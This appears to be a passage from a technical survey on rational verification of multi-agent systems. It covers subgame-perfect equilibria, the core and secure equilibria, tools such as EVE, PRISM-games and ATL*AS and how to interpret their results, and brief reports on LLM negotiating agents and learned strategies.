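In the game that computes λ₁ at a₀, Prover proposes that the token stay at a₀ for ever. If Challenger moves to b, Prover proposes that it stay at b for ever, and agent 1 fails. Under λ₁, Prover can no longer make this second proposal, because agent 2 insists on its own goal at b. Every play Prover can now propose from b visits a₁ infinitely often, so agent 1 succeeds. This makes λ₂ equal to 1 at a₀, and another round leaves λ₂ unchanged.

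The Nash outcomes are the plays consistent with λ₁, because the first round measures what each agent can secure against unrestricted punishment. The subgame-perfect outcomes are the plays consistent with the smallest requirement that the negotiation function leaves unchanged. In the threat variant, that requirement is λ₂, which excludes "a for ever".

An algorithm can avoid repeating the rounds by guessing a requirement and a play, then checking that the play is consistent with the requirement and that the negotiation function leaves the requirement unchanged. Any unchanged requirement will do, since all plays consistent with it are subgame-perfect outcomes. Brice and colleagues show that Prover needs only strategies with a short description, so the algorithm can guess these too, which puts the problem in NP. If the designer adds an LTL specification, the search for a play becomes a model-checking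 problem. Deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies the specification is then PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether every equilibrium does.

For mean-payoff goals, the requirements are numbers, and repeating the rounds may never reach a fixed point. Brice proves that the smallest fixed point still has a description of polynomial size, and that the existence problem with bounds on the agents' payoffs is NP-complete for these goals too.

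Replacing Nash equilibria with subgame-perfect ones doesn't raise the complexity class for parity or mean-payoff goals. But when agents want to reach a target as early as possible, Brice and colleagues report that the non-cooperative check of a leader's strategy rises from coNP-complete to PSPACE-complete. Testing one complete protocol takes only polynomial time for parity, mean-payoff, discounted and earliest-target goals if a single finite-state machine describes all the agents' strategies together.

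Finding a strategy for a leader is harder. Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives*, look for a strategy that satisfies the leader's parity goal against every subgame-perfect response. They use a game with two provers and a challenger:

- The first prover plays the leader's strategy.
- The challenger presents a response that makes the leader fail.
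- The second prover tries to show that this response isn't subgame-perfect.

The first prover must not see the exchange between the other two, because otherwise it could change the leader's strategy from one subgame to another. The resulting algorithm takes doubly exponential time in general and single exponential time for a fixed number of agents. With Nash responses, single exponential time was enough for any number of agents. Polynomial time is still enough when the goals are to reach a target and the number of agents is fixed. The cooperative version is NP-complete for parity goals, as it was for Nash responses.

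### When no response is fully rational

Turn-based games with yes-or-no goals of the kinds used here always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Mean-payoff games may have none, although they always have a Nash equilibrium if they are turn-based. Suppose two agents take turns, starting with agent 1, and each can either continue or stop the game for good. Their long-run averages are:

| Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
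|---|---|---|
| agent 1 stops | 1 | 1 |
| agent 2 stops | 2 | 2 |
| nobody ever stops | 0 | 3 |

This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose it had one. If agent 1 never stopped after some history, agent 2 would do best never to stop either. Agent 1 would then get 0 and would do better by stopping. So agent 1's strategy must be to stop at infinitely many of its turns. If agent 1 continued at one of these turns, agent 2 would stop before the next one, because stopping gives agent 2 a payoff of 2 and waiting gives it only 1. Agent 1 would then get 2 by continuing, but only 1 by stopping as its strategy requires, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

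If a system has no equilibrium, every specification trivially holds in all of its equilibria. Checking the specification against responses that are as rational as possible avoids this problem. For subgame perfection, these responses are defined using an *ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating after any history. The check takes the smallest ε for which such an equilibrium exists and covers every equilibrium at that ε.

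In the stopping game, the smallest ε is 1. If both agents always stop, for example, agent 1 could gain 1 by continuing, and agent 2 could not gain by deviating. Every play of this game is the outcome of some equilibrium with ε = 1, so the specification has to hold on all plays.

The result depends on the units of the rewards. If we divide all of agent 1's rewards by ten, its preferences don't change, but the smallest ε falls to 0.1. A play in which agent 1 stops at its second turn then no longer counts as rational, because agent 2 could have gained a full unit by stopping just before. The check is therefore most meaningful when all rewards measure the same thing, such as money or time.

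Brice proves that this check is P^NP-complete for mean-payoff games. P^NP contains the problems a polynomial-time algorithm can solve using a series of NP queries, each of which may depend on earlier answers. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists for a given ε is in NP, and the smallest such ε has only polynomially many digits. The algorithm finds this smallest ε by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. One more query determines whether an equilibrium with that ε violates the specification.

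The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a game whose smallest ε encodes, as a binary fraction, the formula's first satisfying assignment in dictionary order. If that assignment sets three variables to true, false and true, the smallest ε is ½ + ⅛ = 0.625. So finding out how rational the agents can be means solving a difficult search problem.

### Agents that can make agreements

The stalemate variant needs a notion that considers joint deviations. One such notion is the *strong Nash equilibrium*, in which no group of agents can all gain by deviating together while everyone else's strategies stay fixed. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* objects to keeping those strategies fixed, because agents able to form groups would also respond to the groups that others form. It therefore bases *cooperative rational verification* on the *core*, a notion from cooperative game theory, and assumes that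 agents can make binding agreements.

Let σ be a choice of strategies. With yes-or-no goals, a coalition C has a *beneficial deviation* from σ if

- every member of C fails on the outcome of σ;
- the members have a joint strategy that makes all of them succeed, whatever the other agents do.

The core consists of the choices of strategies from which no coalition has a beneficial deviation. The E-Core problem is to decide whether a specification φ holds on the outcome of some member of the core, and the A-Core problem is to decide whether it holds on the outcome of every member.

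In the stalemate variant, agents 1 and 2 can together guarantee both goals by always passing. Every choice of strategies under which they fail is therefore outside the core, so A-Core holds for **GF** a ∧ **GF** b.

However, the core can contain plays that aren't Nash outcomes. Under Nash equilibrium, a single agent's deviation needs to succeed only against the others' current strategies, but for the core it must succeed whatever strategies the others choose. In the original token game, the play a, b, a, a, a, … belongs to the core but isn't a Nash outcome. Agent 2 doesn't achieve its goal, **GF** b, on this play, but it can't guarantee that goal alone.

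The three notions allow these outcomes in the three games:

| Game | Nash equilibrium | Subgame-perfect equilibrium | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | **G** a ∨ (**GF** a ∧ **GF** b) | **G** a ∨ (**GF** a ∧ **GF** b) | **GF** a |
| threat variant | **GF** a | **F** b ∧ **GF** a | **GF** a |
| stalemate variant | every play | every play | **GF** a ∧ **GF** b |

The core doesn't remove the empty threat, since agent 1 can't guarantee that agent 2 will return the token. Agent 2 could promise to return it and still succeed, but it can't join agent 1's coalition because a coalition contains only agents that currently fail. For the same reason, "a for ever" stays in the core of the original game, even though agent 1 could share the token and still succeed.

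The core is never empty when the goals are LTL formulas. We can find a member of it by starting with any choice of strategies. Whenever a coalition has a beneficial deviation, its members switch to it and keep their new strategies from then on. They now achieve their goals whatever the other agents do, so none of them will join a later deviating coalition. Each switch adds agents to the group that has switched, so the process must end.

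"A coalition can succeed whatever the others do" is exactly what ATL* can express. For a set W of winners, the condition is

⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩ ( φ ∧ ⋀ᵢ∈W γᵢ ∧ ⋀ⱼ∉W ¬γⱼ ) ∧ ⋀_L ¬⟨⟨L⟩⟩ ⋀ⱼ∈L γⱼ,

where Ag is the set of all agents and L ranges over the non-empty coalitions of losers. E-Core holds if this formula is true for some W. It can be long, since it has a part for every coalition of losers, but E-Core and A-Core are still 2EXPTIME-complete for two or more agents, like E-Nash and A-Nash. Because the condition is an ATL* formula, a tool can safely merge bisimilar states before this check.

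The core's worst-case assumption may be too cautious, because the other agents might have to sacrifice their own goals to stop a coalition. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* therefore also defines a *strong core*, for which a deviation has to succeed against the others' current strategies and against every response that lets all the original winners keep winning. The strong core is never empty with two or three agents, but the paper gives a small four-agent game, found by computer search, in which it is. Expressing the strong core in Strategy Logic requires a formula with two alternations, which gives a 3EXPTIME bound for the E-Core and A-Core questions.

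Even the strong core admits "a for ever" in the threat variant. Agent 2's current strategy is to keep the token, so agent 1's deviation fails the first of these tests, whether or not the threat is sensible. The strong core restricts how agents may respond to a deviation, but not the threats already in their strategies.

With mean-payoff goals, the ordinary core can be empty too. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* gives an example with three permanent results:

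| Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each pair of agents can force a particular result by their first moves. Agents 2 and 3 can force B, which both prefer to R. Agents 1 and 3 can force Y, which both prefer to B, and agents 1 and 2 can force R, which both prefer to Y. If the agents never settle on a result, each gets −1, which is worse for all three than any result in the table. Every choice of strategies therefore leaves some coalition with a beneficial deviation, so the core is empty. This cannot happen in a mean-payoff game with one or two agents.

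### Protocols among agents that do not trust each other

Nash equilibrium, subgame perfection and the core all depend on whether agents can gain. A security protocol designer may worry more about whether agents can do harm. Brice considers two people who want to exchange items online, such as money for a piece of digital art. In the simplest protocol, both are supposed to send their part. Each wants above all to avoid sending something and getting nothing back.

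If each party's goal is to avoid being cheated, following the protocol is a Nash equilibrium, because neither is cheated when both follow it. But the seller can also take the money and send nothing, which cheats the buyer and still meets the seller's goal. So the seller has no incentive under Nash equilibrium to choose one over the other.

The usual solution is a trusted third party that steps in when someone complains and makes the other side deliver. This works only if everyone trusts the third party and it has power over both sides. Where no such party exists, Brice proposes to rely on the agents' self-interest and require a *strong secure equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, no coalition can harm another agent without also harming one of its own members. It combines *strong equilibrium*, which considers coalitions, with *secure equilibrium*, which applies the same condition to single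 deviators. With yes-or-no goals, a deviation harms an agent if it makes the agent fail when it would have succeeded under the protocol.

In the original token game, always passing is a subgame-perfect equilibrium but not a secure one, because agent 1 can keep the token for ever and still satisfy **GF** a while preventing agent 2 from satisfying **GF** b. The same deviation rules out every other protocol whose outcome satisfies φ. In the stalemate variant, always passing is secure, because an agent that keeps the token for ever also fails to achieve its own goal. A designer worried about malicious agents should therefore want each agent's success to depend on that agent following the protocol.

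The harm condition alone doesn't make the protocol useful, because no agent can be cheated if none ever sends anything. A designer also has to specify which agents must succeed and include the completed exchange in their goals.

Some games have no strong secure equilibrium. Suppose agent 3 decides at the first step whether agent 1 or agent 2 will win, and agent 3's own goal is always true. Whichever agent wins under the protocol, agent 3 can make the other one win instead and still achieve its own goal.

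For turn-based games, we can adapt the direct tree automaton to test for harmful deviations. Let W be the set of agents that succeed on the outcome. The automaton sends copies along all branches of the tree, and each copy records the set D of agents that have departed from their labels so far. A branch passes if one of these conditions holds:

- every agent in W outside D succeeds on the branch;
- some agent in W that belongs to D fails on it.

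For the protocol "always pass" in the original game, the branch a, a, a, … has D = {1}. Agent 2 fails and agent 1 succeeds, so the automaton rejects the protocol. Coalitions do not need separate checks, because members who never deviate only add to the list of agents the coalition must not harm.

Brice shows that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a strong secure equilibrium with given winners and losers exists when the agents' parity goals are defined on the states of the game. The problem is EXPTIME-complete when a separate parity automaton defines each agent's goal, probably because the number of joint states of these automata can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

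### Which notion to use

The right notion of rational behaviour depends on what the real agents can do and what they might want. The complexities below are for the some-equilibrium question, except the one for responses that are as rational as possible, which is for the every-equilibrium question. The parity and mean-payoff results are for turn-based games.

| Notion | Deviations it rules out | Existence | Cost | When to use it |
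|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | one agent gains by changing its strategy | always in turn-based games with yes-or-no goals; not always with simultaneous moves | 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL, NP-complete for parity | agents really will carry out their threats, for instance because their programs are fixed |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | one agent gains after some history | always in turn-based games with yes-or-no goals; not always for mean payoff | NP-complete for parity and mean payoff | agents can reconsider after a deviation |
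| Subgame-perfect, as rational as possible | one agent gains more than the smallest possible ε after some history | always for mean payoff | P^NP-complete for mean payoff | fully rational responses may not exist and rewards share a unit |
| Core | a coalition of losers can guarantee success for all its members | always for LTL; not always for mean payoff with three or more agents | 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL | agents can make binding agreements |
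| Strong core | the same, but only against responses that keep the original winners winning | always for two or three agents with LTL goals; not always for four | in 3EXPTIME for LTL | agents can make binding agreements and won't give up their own goals to stop a coalition |
| Strong secure equilibrium | a coalition harms an outsider without harming a member | not always | PSPACE-complete for parity, EXPTIME-complete for goals given by parity automata | agents may be malicious, but not at their own expense |

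## Running a check and reading the answer

A designer can solve E-Nash and A-Nash with the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), a free tool in which Gutierrez and colleagues implemented their algorithm based on punishment regions. Other tools answer related questions, and it is easy to mistake their results for statements about equilibria.

### A check with EVE

The input is a text file with one reactive module per agent, like the earlier description of the token game, plus an LTL goal for each agent and the specification φ. The tool's code repository, *Equilibrium Verification Environment*, gives one command for each question. For a file called `token`, they are:

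```
python main.py n token      existence
python main.py e token      E-Nash
python main.py a token      A-Nash
```

The option `-d` draws the resulting structures, and `-v` prints more detail. A web version, the University of Oxford's *EVE Online*, needs no installation but stops after 300 seconds.

EVE uses two existing programs, LTL2BA to begin translating the goals into automata and PGSolver to solve the parity games. EVE returns YES or NO for each check. If the answer for existence is YES, it also reports a set of winners. If the answer for A-Nash is NO, it can return the strategies of an equilibrium that violates φ. For the token game, we expect YES for existence and E-Nash and NO for A-Nash, from our analysis by hand.

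The University of Oxford also provides example files. In one, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails in every round, forever. Alice wants the coins to match infinitely often, and Bob wants them to differ infinitely often. The one-round version has no equilibrium, but the repeated game does, because both players can win by alternating between matching and differing. Both must win in every equilibrium, because a losing player could predict the other's fixed strategy and choose the right side every time. A-Nash therefore holds for "the coins match infinitely often and differ infinitely often".

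### The published experiments

Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with PRALINE, which computes Nash equilibria in simultaneous games with Büchi-like goals, and MCMAS, which can check formulas of Strategy Logic. They ran the tests on a desktop PC with 8 GB of memory and limited each check to two hours.

One test system is a gossip protocol, in which servers alternate between serving clients and exchanging updates. Another is a replica control protocol, in which agents vote on who may access a shared data item. These are some of the times for the existence question, in seconds:

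| System | Agents | States | Edges | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gossip | 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 761 |
| gossip | 6 | 64 | 729 | 17 | 255 | timeout |
| gossip | 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697 | timeout | timeout |
| replica control | 5 | 6 | 112 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 1,729 |
| replica control | 7 | 8 | 576 | 33 | 2,160 | timeout |
| replica control | 8 | 9 | 1,280 | 167 | timeout | timeout |

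EVE was the fastest tool on all but the smallest systems, though it took more than an hour on the gossip protocol with eight agents. Its E-Nash and A-Nash checks were slower than its existence check, taking 634 and 336 seconds with six gossiping servers and timing out with seven. The other two tools have no command for E-Nash or A-Nash, so Gutierrez and colleagues gave them the enlarged game with two extra heads-or-tails players. The existence times therefore compare the tools more fairly.

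We can learn little about the value of equilibrium reasoning from these tests, because each property they check either holds on every run or fails on every run. In the gossip protocol, a server that is exchanging updates returns to its clients at the next step if another server is exchanging updates too. So the servers can't all exchange updates forever, and some server serves clients infinitely often, on *every* run. An ordinary model checker could confirm both properties tested in the experiment. In the replica protocol, the voting queue always leads back to a data access, so the property that the data is never updated fails on every run.

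The remaining replica property is that every agent gets access infinitely often in all equilibria. Gutierrez and colleagues report that EVE verified it, but the result conflicts with their description of the protocol. If every agent always votes no, the queue moves to its last agent, who gets access without a vote, and then starts again. None of the other agents can get access by changing its own votes, because agents don't vote on their own requests. This is an equilibrium in which only one agent ever gets access, so either the tested model differs from the description or the reported result is wrong. Gutierrez and colleagues say they chose these systems only to measure performance.

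A third test uses the earlier example of two robots on a grid, with obstacles placed at random. E-Nash took an average of 1.6 seconds on a 4 × 4 grid and 22.5 seconds on a 5 × 5 grid. Numbering five columns takes three bits instead of two, and the specification compares the robots' positions bit by bit, so its automaton becomes much larger. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is building the parity game from the formulas and modules, and that solving it is quicker. In *Faster Parity Games Solver for Faster Rational Verification*, one of them, Najib, proposes a student project to replace PGSolver with a faster program. This would speed up only the solving step, which took less time in their measurements.

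### What the other tools check

MCMAS has two extensions for Strategy Logic. The first accepts the full language, so a user can write the formulas for existence, E-Nash and A-Nash, but it supports only memoryless strategies. The second, MCMAS-SL[1G], allows strategies with memory but accepts only one-goal formulas, which can't express the usual equilibrium condition.

ATL\*AS (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) checks whether a group of agents can force a temporal property whatever the others do. It translates the question into a parity game and represents sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing them. On a scheduling problem with six processes and 257 states, it took 21 seconds, while MCMAS-SL[1G] took almost 17 hours.

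ATL\* can't express Nash equilibrium, so ATL\*AS doesn't decide E-Nash or A-Nash. ATL\*AS suits cases where the designer expects an attacker. In one case study, two defenders protect five servers, and the tool finds the smallest budget with which they can guarantee that a server doesn't stay compromised. This budget is between 10 and 14 units, depending on how the defenders interpret warning signs. ATL\*AS could also decide E-Core for small numbers of agents, since the condition for the core is an ATL\* formula, but Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli don't test this.

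PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, handles games with chance. It looks for a Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which is a different problem from E-Nash or A-Nash. In the token game, both agents would succeed in such an equilibrium, so the user would never see the equilibrium in which agent 1 keeps the token. PRISM-games' *Publications* also lists a 2022 method for *correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by ignoring the recommendation.

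| Tool | Equilibrium question | Strategies | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVE | existence, E-Nash, A-Nash | with memory | code public, no numbered releases |
| PRALINE | finds a Nash equilibrium | with memory | version 1.3 |
| MCMAS, full Strategy Logic | any that the user writes as a formula | memoryless | introduced in 2014 |
| MCMAS-SL[1G] | none | with memory | introduced in 2015 |
| PRISM-games | best equilibrium by total payoff | may use randomness | version 3.2.1, January 2024 |
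| ATL\*AS | none | with memory | code public since 2025 |

Only PRISM itself shows clear signs of current maintenance. It reached version 4.11 on 9 October 2026, while PRISM-games still offers its January 2024 version. The eve-mas group, which hosts EVE's code, has published no releases, and one version of the installation instructions requires the OCaml programming language in version 4.07, from 2018, or older. A designer who depends on EVE will probably have to maintain an old software environment or use the web version.

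### From YES or NO to a conclusion

We should run the existence check first. If it returns NO, a YES to A-Nash is vacuous.

A tool can also return NO for existence because it restricts which strategies players may use. Gutierrez and colleagues tested EVE, PRALINE and MCMAS on the three-player game in which player 3 has to know whom to punish, and enlarged the game by adding layers of states. MCMAS found an equilibrium in the versions with 6 and 9 states. In the version with 12 states, EVE and PRALINE found one but MCMAS did not, because the larger game needs strategies with memory. With the merged state, only EVE found equilibria, because it is the only one of the three that lets strategies observe actions. Each tool's answers were correct under its own conventions, but a user who didn't know those conventions would draw opposite conclusions from different tools.

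If the answer to A-Nash is NO, the designer should look at the counterexample. Its play shows which agents fail to achieve their goals, and its strategies show how the others would punish them for deviating. In the threat variant of the token game, for example, the counterexample could depend on agent 2's empty threat to keep the token. If the real agent wouldn't carry out the threat, the designer should repeat the check with subgame-perfect equilibria. This requires a different algorithm, because EVE covers only Nash equilibria.

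The tool returns one counterexample, but there may be others with a different cause, which we can search for with another E-Nash check. In the original token game, the counterexample to φ is the play where agent 1 never passes the token. To look for others, we run E-Nash on ¬φ ∧ **F** b. The answer is NO, so agent 1 keeping the token from the start is the only problem to fix.

A positive answer needs testing too, because the goals are usually a guess. In the original token game, **GF** a holds in every equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 also wants the token at b infinitely often, so that its goal is **GF** a ∧ **GF** b. Agent 1 now wants everything the designer wants, but if agent 2 always keeps the token, agent 1 no longer has a strategy that reaches its goal, so it has no reason not to pass the token. The play a, b, b, b, … becomes an equilibrium outcome, and **GF** a no longer holds in every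 equilibrium.

For E-Nash, a series of YES answers under slightly different goals is weak evidence, because each may rely on a different protocol. Fixing one protocol and running the membership check under every variant of the goals is better, and it needs only ordinary model checking when nothing is random. "Always pass" remains an equilibrium after the change to agent 1's goal, since both agents still succeed, but not if agent 1 wants the token at a as often as possible.

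*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) applies the same idea to games whose transition probabilities are uncertain. A *robust Nash equilibrium* is a single set of strategies from which no agent can gain by deviating under any of the probabilities considered possible.

### When the check does not finish

A timeout leaves the question unanswered. EVE's experiment scripts report separate times for reading the file, building the parity game, solving it and running the final check, which helps to locate the problem. If building the game takes most of the time, the goals or the modules are too complex. If existence finishes but E-Nash doesn't, the likely cause is the automaton for φ. In the robot example, an extra module could record whether a collision has happened, so that the specification refers to one variable instead of comparing coordinates.

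We can sometimes replace the goals with simpler ones, such as GR(1) formulas, or with goals about finite plays if the real system stops. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli found that ATL\*AS was often several orders of magnitude faster on finite plays. Long formulas were still a problem. On a model with only about a thousand states, all three translation programs they used ran out of resources once the formula contained 19 nested "eventually" conditions.

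Simplifying the model is riskier here than in ordinary model checking, where a formula φ that holds on every run still does so after we remove some actions. This isn't true for equilibria, because removing an action also removes deviations. If we delete agent 1's action "keep" from the token game, agent 2 can hold the token at b forever and agent 1 can't stop it. **GF** a held in every equilibrium before the deletion but doesn't afterwards. Adding actions can be just as misleading, since an extra deviation may eliminate the only bad equilibrium. Merging bisimilar states is safe in EVE, but after most other simplifications we have to argue separately that the answer also holds for the original system.

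### If the agents have other goals

A correct check can still fail to predict what the agents do if their goals differ from those in the model. Gutierrez and colleagues assume that users delegate goals to their software agents. This is reasonable when the designer can read the program or the user's instructions, but much less so when the agents belong to strangers. Running the check with several plausible sets of goals helps only if the agents' actual goals are among them.

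Agents with the same goals may also differ in their attitude to risk. Brice studies games with chance in which each player uses its own measure of risk. If players maximise their expected payoff, no algorithm can decide in general whether there is an equilibrium within given payoff bounds. If all players are extremely cautious or extremely optimistic, the problem becomes NP-complete. Those assumptions are extreme, but a designer may find it easier to defend the claim that an agent avoids the worst case than an exact probability calculation.

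For agents built on language models, the goal in the prompt may not determine the behaviour. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two Llama models, both far behind the strongest current systems, in bargaining and auctions. Model checking of multi-agent systems is well established, but to Albayaydh and Zhao's knowledge nobody has used it to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. They used a much lighter method, a program that checks each message against the protocol's rules before delivering it. Unlike full model checking, this doesn't prove properties of the whole state space, but they consider it practical at the scale and speed of a live system, although they didn't measure the delay it adds. In bargaining, with 30 trials per condition, it made both models' results more consistent. It can't detect manipulation in messages that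 obey the rules. In the auction, bidding one's true value is optimal whatever the others bid. One model did so in all 30 trials and the other in only one, although the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. The inexact bids ranged from 75 to 100 for an item worth 90, so they would have won at the same price against truthful rivals, whose values were 40 and 65. This departure from rationality is mild, but a check based on the prompt alone would not have predicted which model bids exactly.

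### If the agents cannot find an equilibrium

*Information Theory*, an article on game theory for players with limited reasoning ability, calls full rationality essentially untenable, if only because real people can't do the necessary computations. The complexity results for rational verification strengthen this objection. If a verification tool needs doubly exponential time to find an equilibrium, we can hardly assume that a small program will find one while it runs.

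One reply is that the designer can do this work in advance. Once a protocol is public, an agent only needs to check that it can't gain by deviating, which is much easier than finding the protocol. This supports E-Nash, but agents without a published protocol may not reach any of the equilibria that A-Nash covers.

Another reply is that agents might reach an equilibrium by learning. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, study this for games with unknown transition probabilities. Each agent has a temporal goal for a finite episode and a required probability of reaching it. An automaton follows the episode and gives the agent a reward of 1 at the end if the goal holds. The agents then train together using standard reinforcement learning methods.

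To test whether the learned strategies are stable, Adalat and colleagues freeze all agents except one and train that one further. They repeat this for each agent and add up the gains in probability. They treat an individual gain of up to 0.05 as negligible. The following results are for the best-performing agent and method in each of eight games, averaged over five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each:

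| Game | Required probability | Measured probability | Total gain found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, two players | 0.1 | 0.979 | 0.000 |
| Pursuit with capture, two players | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Pursuit, three players | 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.008 |
| Pursuit with capture, three players | 0.8 | 0.969 | 0.002 |
| Coins | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.044 |
| Stag hunt | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Commons harvest | 0.8 | 0.817 | 0.206 |
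| Territory | 0.25 | 0.923 | 0.031 |

All eight measured probabilities exceed the requirement. In the harvest game, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.774 to 0.860, so the true probability may be below the required 0.8. The gain of 0.206 also suggests that the agents had not reached an equilibrium in that game.

A gain of zero doesn't prove stability either, because the additional training may miss a better strategy. This seems to have happened in the two-player capture game, where a guard tries to catch an intruder. Adalat and colleagues calculate that with best play on both sides the guard succeeds with a probability of about 0.13, so it has a strategy that achieves this against any intruder. Yet the learned intruder escaped in practically every test episode. The guard could therefore have gained about 0.13 by changing its strategy, well above the tolerance of 0.05, but the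 additional training found no gain.

The same calculation shows that some requirements are impossible to meet. The guard needed to succeed with a probability of 0.3, but its probability of success is at most 0.18 in any equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.05. More training can't change this, and learning alone would not reveal it, because a failed search doesn't rule out a suitable equilibrium.

Nash-Q learning is the only method proven to converge to an equilibrium, and the proof needs additional conditions. In the experiments, it finished only on the stag hunt and timed out after 96 hours on the other games. The faster methods have no convergence guarantee. Learning makes it more plausible that agents can find nearly stable behaviour without solving the game, but it produces only one set of strategies and does not show what holds in all equilibria. The agents in the experiments also trained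 together, which agents from different owners may never do.

### If the agents do not coordinate

A-Nash covers every equilibrium, but it assumes that all agents play their parts in the same one. This assumption can fail because even perfectly rational agents may expect different equilibria.

The token game with exchanged goals shows why this matters. Agent 1 wants **GF** b, agent 2 wants **GF** a, and A-Nash holds for φ = **GF** a ∧ **GF** b. Consider two of its equilibria:

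- Agent 2 always passes at once. Agent 1 also passes at once, but keeps the token forever if agent 2 ever delays.
- Agent 1 always passes at once. Agent 2 keeps the token for one extra step each time and then passes it.

Suppose agent 1 follows the first equilibrium and agent 2 follows the second. The play is a, b, b, a, a, a, …, because agent 1 treats the delay as a deviation and stops passing. φ fails on this play, even though φ holds in every equilibrium and each agent uses a strategy from some equilibrium.

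In this game, subgame perfection solves the problem. Agent 1 misses its own goal if it keeps the token forever, so that reaction can't be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In any such equilibrium, each agent eventually passes the token after every history, so the two strategies satisfy φ even if they come from different subgame-perfect equilibria. This isn't true of games in general, so a designer who relies on it has to check the combinations as well.

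Shared reasoning might help agents choose the same equilibrium without communicating. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (2017) compares several principles for playing games in which all players win or lose together. Stronger principles solve more games, but it is unclear which of them are purely rational and which are conventions the players would have to share. A published protocol gives the players such a convention.

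*Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (2024) checks a specification under the assumption that all players are rational, all know this, all know that they know it, and so on. This replaces the assumption of equilibrium, so the players don't have to expect the same one. The published results cover only memoryless strategies. They also assume that whatever a player knows is true, so they don't apply to players with mistaken beliefs about each other.
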